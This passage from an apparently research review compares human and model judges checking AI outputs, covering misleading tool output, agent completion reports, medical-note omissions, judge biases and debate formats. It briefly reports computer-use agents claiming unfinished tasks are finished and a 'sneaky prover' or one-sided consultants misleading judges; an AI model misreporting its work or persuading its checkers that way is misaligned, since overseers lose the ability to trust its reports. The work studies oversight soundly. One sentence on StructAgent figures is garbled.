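| A page number was only an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the last kind of defect, the clear wording only added a short tag to the number. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce this distinction, for example by checking the type of number it receives.

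The two wordings contained different facts, so these results don't show that models are oddly sensitive to style. A person who saw only "Found 20 document(s)" could easily make the same mistake. The wordings also gave different instructions. One misleading version said the agent could tell the user a word was absent, while the clear version told it not to, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. It also used only false answers. The models detected more of them, but they might also have rejected more true answers.

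In a control test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading misleading output about search coverage or the number of results. Two models judged whether each answer was supported and, separately, whether it was correct. They made each judgment both with and without the missing facts.

| Question | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
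|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Acceptance fell to zero only when the models were given the facts and asked whether the answer was correct. GopherCite's human raters similarly approved false answers that the accompanying quotes supported. A team that shows a judge quotes or tool output therefore also has to decide what to ask about them.

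### Structured evidence of finished work

An agent that operates a computer may report a task as finished when it isn't. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to check such reports. One relied on screenshots alone, and the other could use structured evidence, such as files, command outputs and web addresses. The researchers tested both on 354 runs and used the benchmark's own checker to determine which runs had succeeded.

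Structured evidence raised the share of successful runs that the judge accepted from 67% to 81%, and F1 from 0.70 to 0.76. But the judge seems mainly to have become more lenient, and it may have become worse at catching failures. These figures imply that for every 100 successful runs, the judge also accepted about 24 failed runs with screenshots and 32 with structured evidence. If 62% of the runs succeeded, the agent's overall score on the benchmark, the share of failed runs that the judge caught fell from roughly 60% to 47%. These estimates come from rounded figures, but rounding can't explain the rise in accepted failures.

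Wu and colleagues also reviewed 100 intermediate checks on which the two methods disagreed. Structured evidence was right in 63%, screenshots were right in 31%, and the rest were unclear. Screenshots were sometimes right because the structured evidence was out of date.

The researchers then had a judge choose the best of several finished runs. Success rates were higher with three runs to choose from than with one. The gains were larger for spreadsheets, web browsing and programming than for word processing and image editing. Wu and colleagues think this is because the first three kinds of task leave a clearer final state, such as the contents of a cell or file. That is plausible, but the test varied the number of runs, not how the judge saw them, so it doesn't show that a structured final state helps a judge choose.

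### Confirmed errors and detected errors

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited the notes that three commercial AI products wrote about 142 medical consultations. A language model listed possible errors, and a panel of two models, with a third to break ties, reviewed those the first model rated as important. The panel's instructions were to refute a possible error whenever there was a defensible reason to. The panel confirmed 32.2% of 115 possible errors in doses or measured values, but only 6.1% of 1,284 possible omissions.

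These are confirmation rates, the share of proposed errors that are confirmed on review. Unlike detection rates, they leave out real errors that nobody proposed. The hypothetical figures below show how much the two rates can differ.

| | Real errors in the notes | Proposed | Confirmed (all real) | Confirmation rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 100 | 25 | 8 | 32% | 8% |
| Omissions | 100 | 400 | 24 | 6% | 24% |

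Here the panel confirms a much smaller share of the proposed omissions, but the full system detects three times as many real omissions.

The confirmation rate also depends heavily on the instructions. The stricter of the two models reviewed 1,295 of the candidates under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the original one and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

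The low rate for omissions may be partly justified. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a model classified 65% as unimportant or not belonging in such a note, and another 25% as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. A physician reviewed ten rejected omissions, reached a decision on eight, and agreed with the panel on all eight.

However, two clinicians who saw 13 other rejected candidates, all rated important, considered every one a real error. They accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw in these sessions. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone flags.

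To measure detection of known errors, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a companion experiment in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They removed a known fact from 293 notes and added or altered something in 202. Across eight simple ways of asking a model to judge the notes, it scored those with an addition or alteration below the intact versions 79% to 94% of the time. It scored notes with an omission below the intact versions 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On single notes, the best of the scoring methods detected 8.3% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of intact notes.

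This weakness depends partly on the model. With a Gemini model, one of the eight methods detected about 20% of omissions in the same notes, with false alarms below 4%.

Checking the note fact by fact helped more. A model first lists the facts in the consultation without seeing the note, and a judge then says whether the note contains each one. The program flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This format detected 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and it identified the missing fact.

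On a smaller set of notes, a judge giving one overall score ranked intact notes above incomplete ones 57% of the time, or 63% when it was given a list of facts. Asking for a verdict on each fact raised this to 79%. When the program averaged those verdicts, it detected 7.6% of omissions with false alarms at 2.1%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. When it instead flagged any missing critical fact, it detected 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

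Human judges may not share the models' particular weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about a quarter to a third of the other errors. The task and texts were different, so this is only weak evidence.

### Biases towards wording, length and references

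Jeffries cites 2023 research in which model judges favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. Other studies from that year found that swapping the order of two answers could reverse a model's choice, and that changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning could greatly alter a model's accuracy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found position bias, which was stronger in debates than in their other formats. They concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough and that they didn't need to judge every debate twice.

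A newer test shows that changing a judge's prompt can make it stricter without making it better at telling texts with errors from texts without them. Fox and colleagues gave a model 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error. When they added an instruction to check that the text was complete, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. At thresholds that gave both prompts a 10% false alarm rate, the model detected the same share of errors with either one.

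Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five kinds of instruction and found that the best kind depended heavily on the model. One person labelled all the test items, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but a team that replaces its judge model should still retest its instructions.

Length bias is a particular problem when comparing formats, because an explanation or a list of claims makes an answer longer, and a judge could prefer the format for its length alone. References could have a similar effect. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even irrelevant citations raised people's trust.

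A researcher can test for these biases by showing a model the same wrong answer in five versions: bare, with a relevant citation, with an irrelevant citation, with neutral padding that matches the length of the format under test, and with headings and bullet points but no new content. If padding raises acceptance as much as an explanation does, the explanation's content probably isn't what persuades the judge.

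### Where models and people differ

A model doesn't tire, and it can process all the evidence it receives, while most people never open a link. But it may not use the evidence it has. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system that paired a small model with one search method wrongly returned "not enough information" on 34 claims. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases, and the system's validation rules overturned its verdict in the other 18.

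One of those claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The validation rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A program that detects such a mismatch could instead query the model again or send the case to a person. Pavlíček and colleagues also found that identical requests sometimes received different verdicts.

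Repeated judgments from one model seem to add less than judgments from several people. In the benchmark by Fox and colleagues, asking the model eight times instead of once raised its success at ranking intact notes above incomplete ones by at most five percentage points. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, majority votes among people were about 11 points more accurate than individual ratings, though practice may explain part of that gain. A vote can cancel out people's mistakes because they differ, but repeated judgments from one model tend to share the same mistakes.

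More reasoning has had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason step by step either lowered their accuracy or made no clear difference. Using a newer model, Fox and colleagues found that more reasoning raised a plain judge's success at ranking incomplete notes from 57% to 67%, but barely changed the results of a judge with a more elaborate prompt.

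### How persuasion affects both

Persuasive one-sided arguments mislead both human and model judges. Khan and colleagues' consultants misled people and models, and the sneaky prover misled its small verifier.

The evidence about confident wording is less complete. Sun and colleagues found that people accepted more answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence. The experiments with model judges changed whole arguments, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. Giving a model judge the same answers and final sentences that Sun and colleagues showed people would allow a direct comparison.

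### What each kind of judge has tested

The table summarises how far the experiments with people and models overlap.

| Format | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate over a hidden text | More accurate than consultancy (Khan and colleagues) | The same result (Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues) |
| Debate without a hidden text | Accuracy rose (Carro and colleagues) | Mixed (Kenton and colleagues) or no correction (Carro and colleagues) |
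| Quotes without arguments | Slightly better than with arguments (Parrish and colleagues) | Better than with arguments (Khan and colleagues) |
| Solutions trained to be checkable | Easier to judge over the rounds (Kirchner and colleagues) | Used to train the small verifier (Kirchner and colleagues) |
| Splitting into claims or steps | No clear gain from subtasks (Xu and colleagues) | Depends on the checker and the split (Hu and colleagues) |
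| Links beside an answer | More wrong answers rejected (Kim and colleagues) | No matching test |
| Evidence without a verdict | Fewer wrong answers accepted than with an explanation (Irons and colleagues) | No matching test |
| Graphs and pseudo-code | Better than plain steps in one experiment (Zhou and colleagues) | No matching test |
| Structured evidence of a computer's state | No matching test | More successes accepted, but probably more failures too (Wu and colleagues) |
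| A verdict on each expected fact | No matching test | More omissions detected (Fox and colleagues) |

Even where both columns have results, the experiments are often not closely comparable. The people who did best with quotes alone could also read the story for 90 seconds, while the models had no access to it. The experiments on splitting gave people parts of a question and models parts of a finished answer.

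The rows with no matching test include links and evidence-only displays, which are common in products. Researchers could fill some of these gaps cheaply by running a model on the answers and displays from an existing human study. Irons and colleagues' material would work well because it includes wrong answers designed to be plausible, with three kinds of support for each. If a model also missed about 60% of the errors when it read the explanations, that would be good evidence that explanations mislead both human and model judges.
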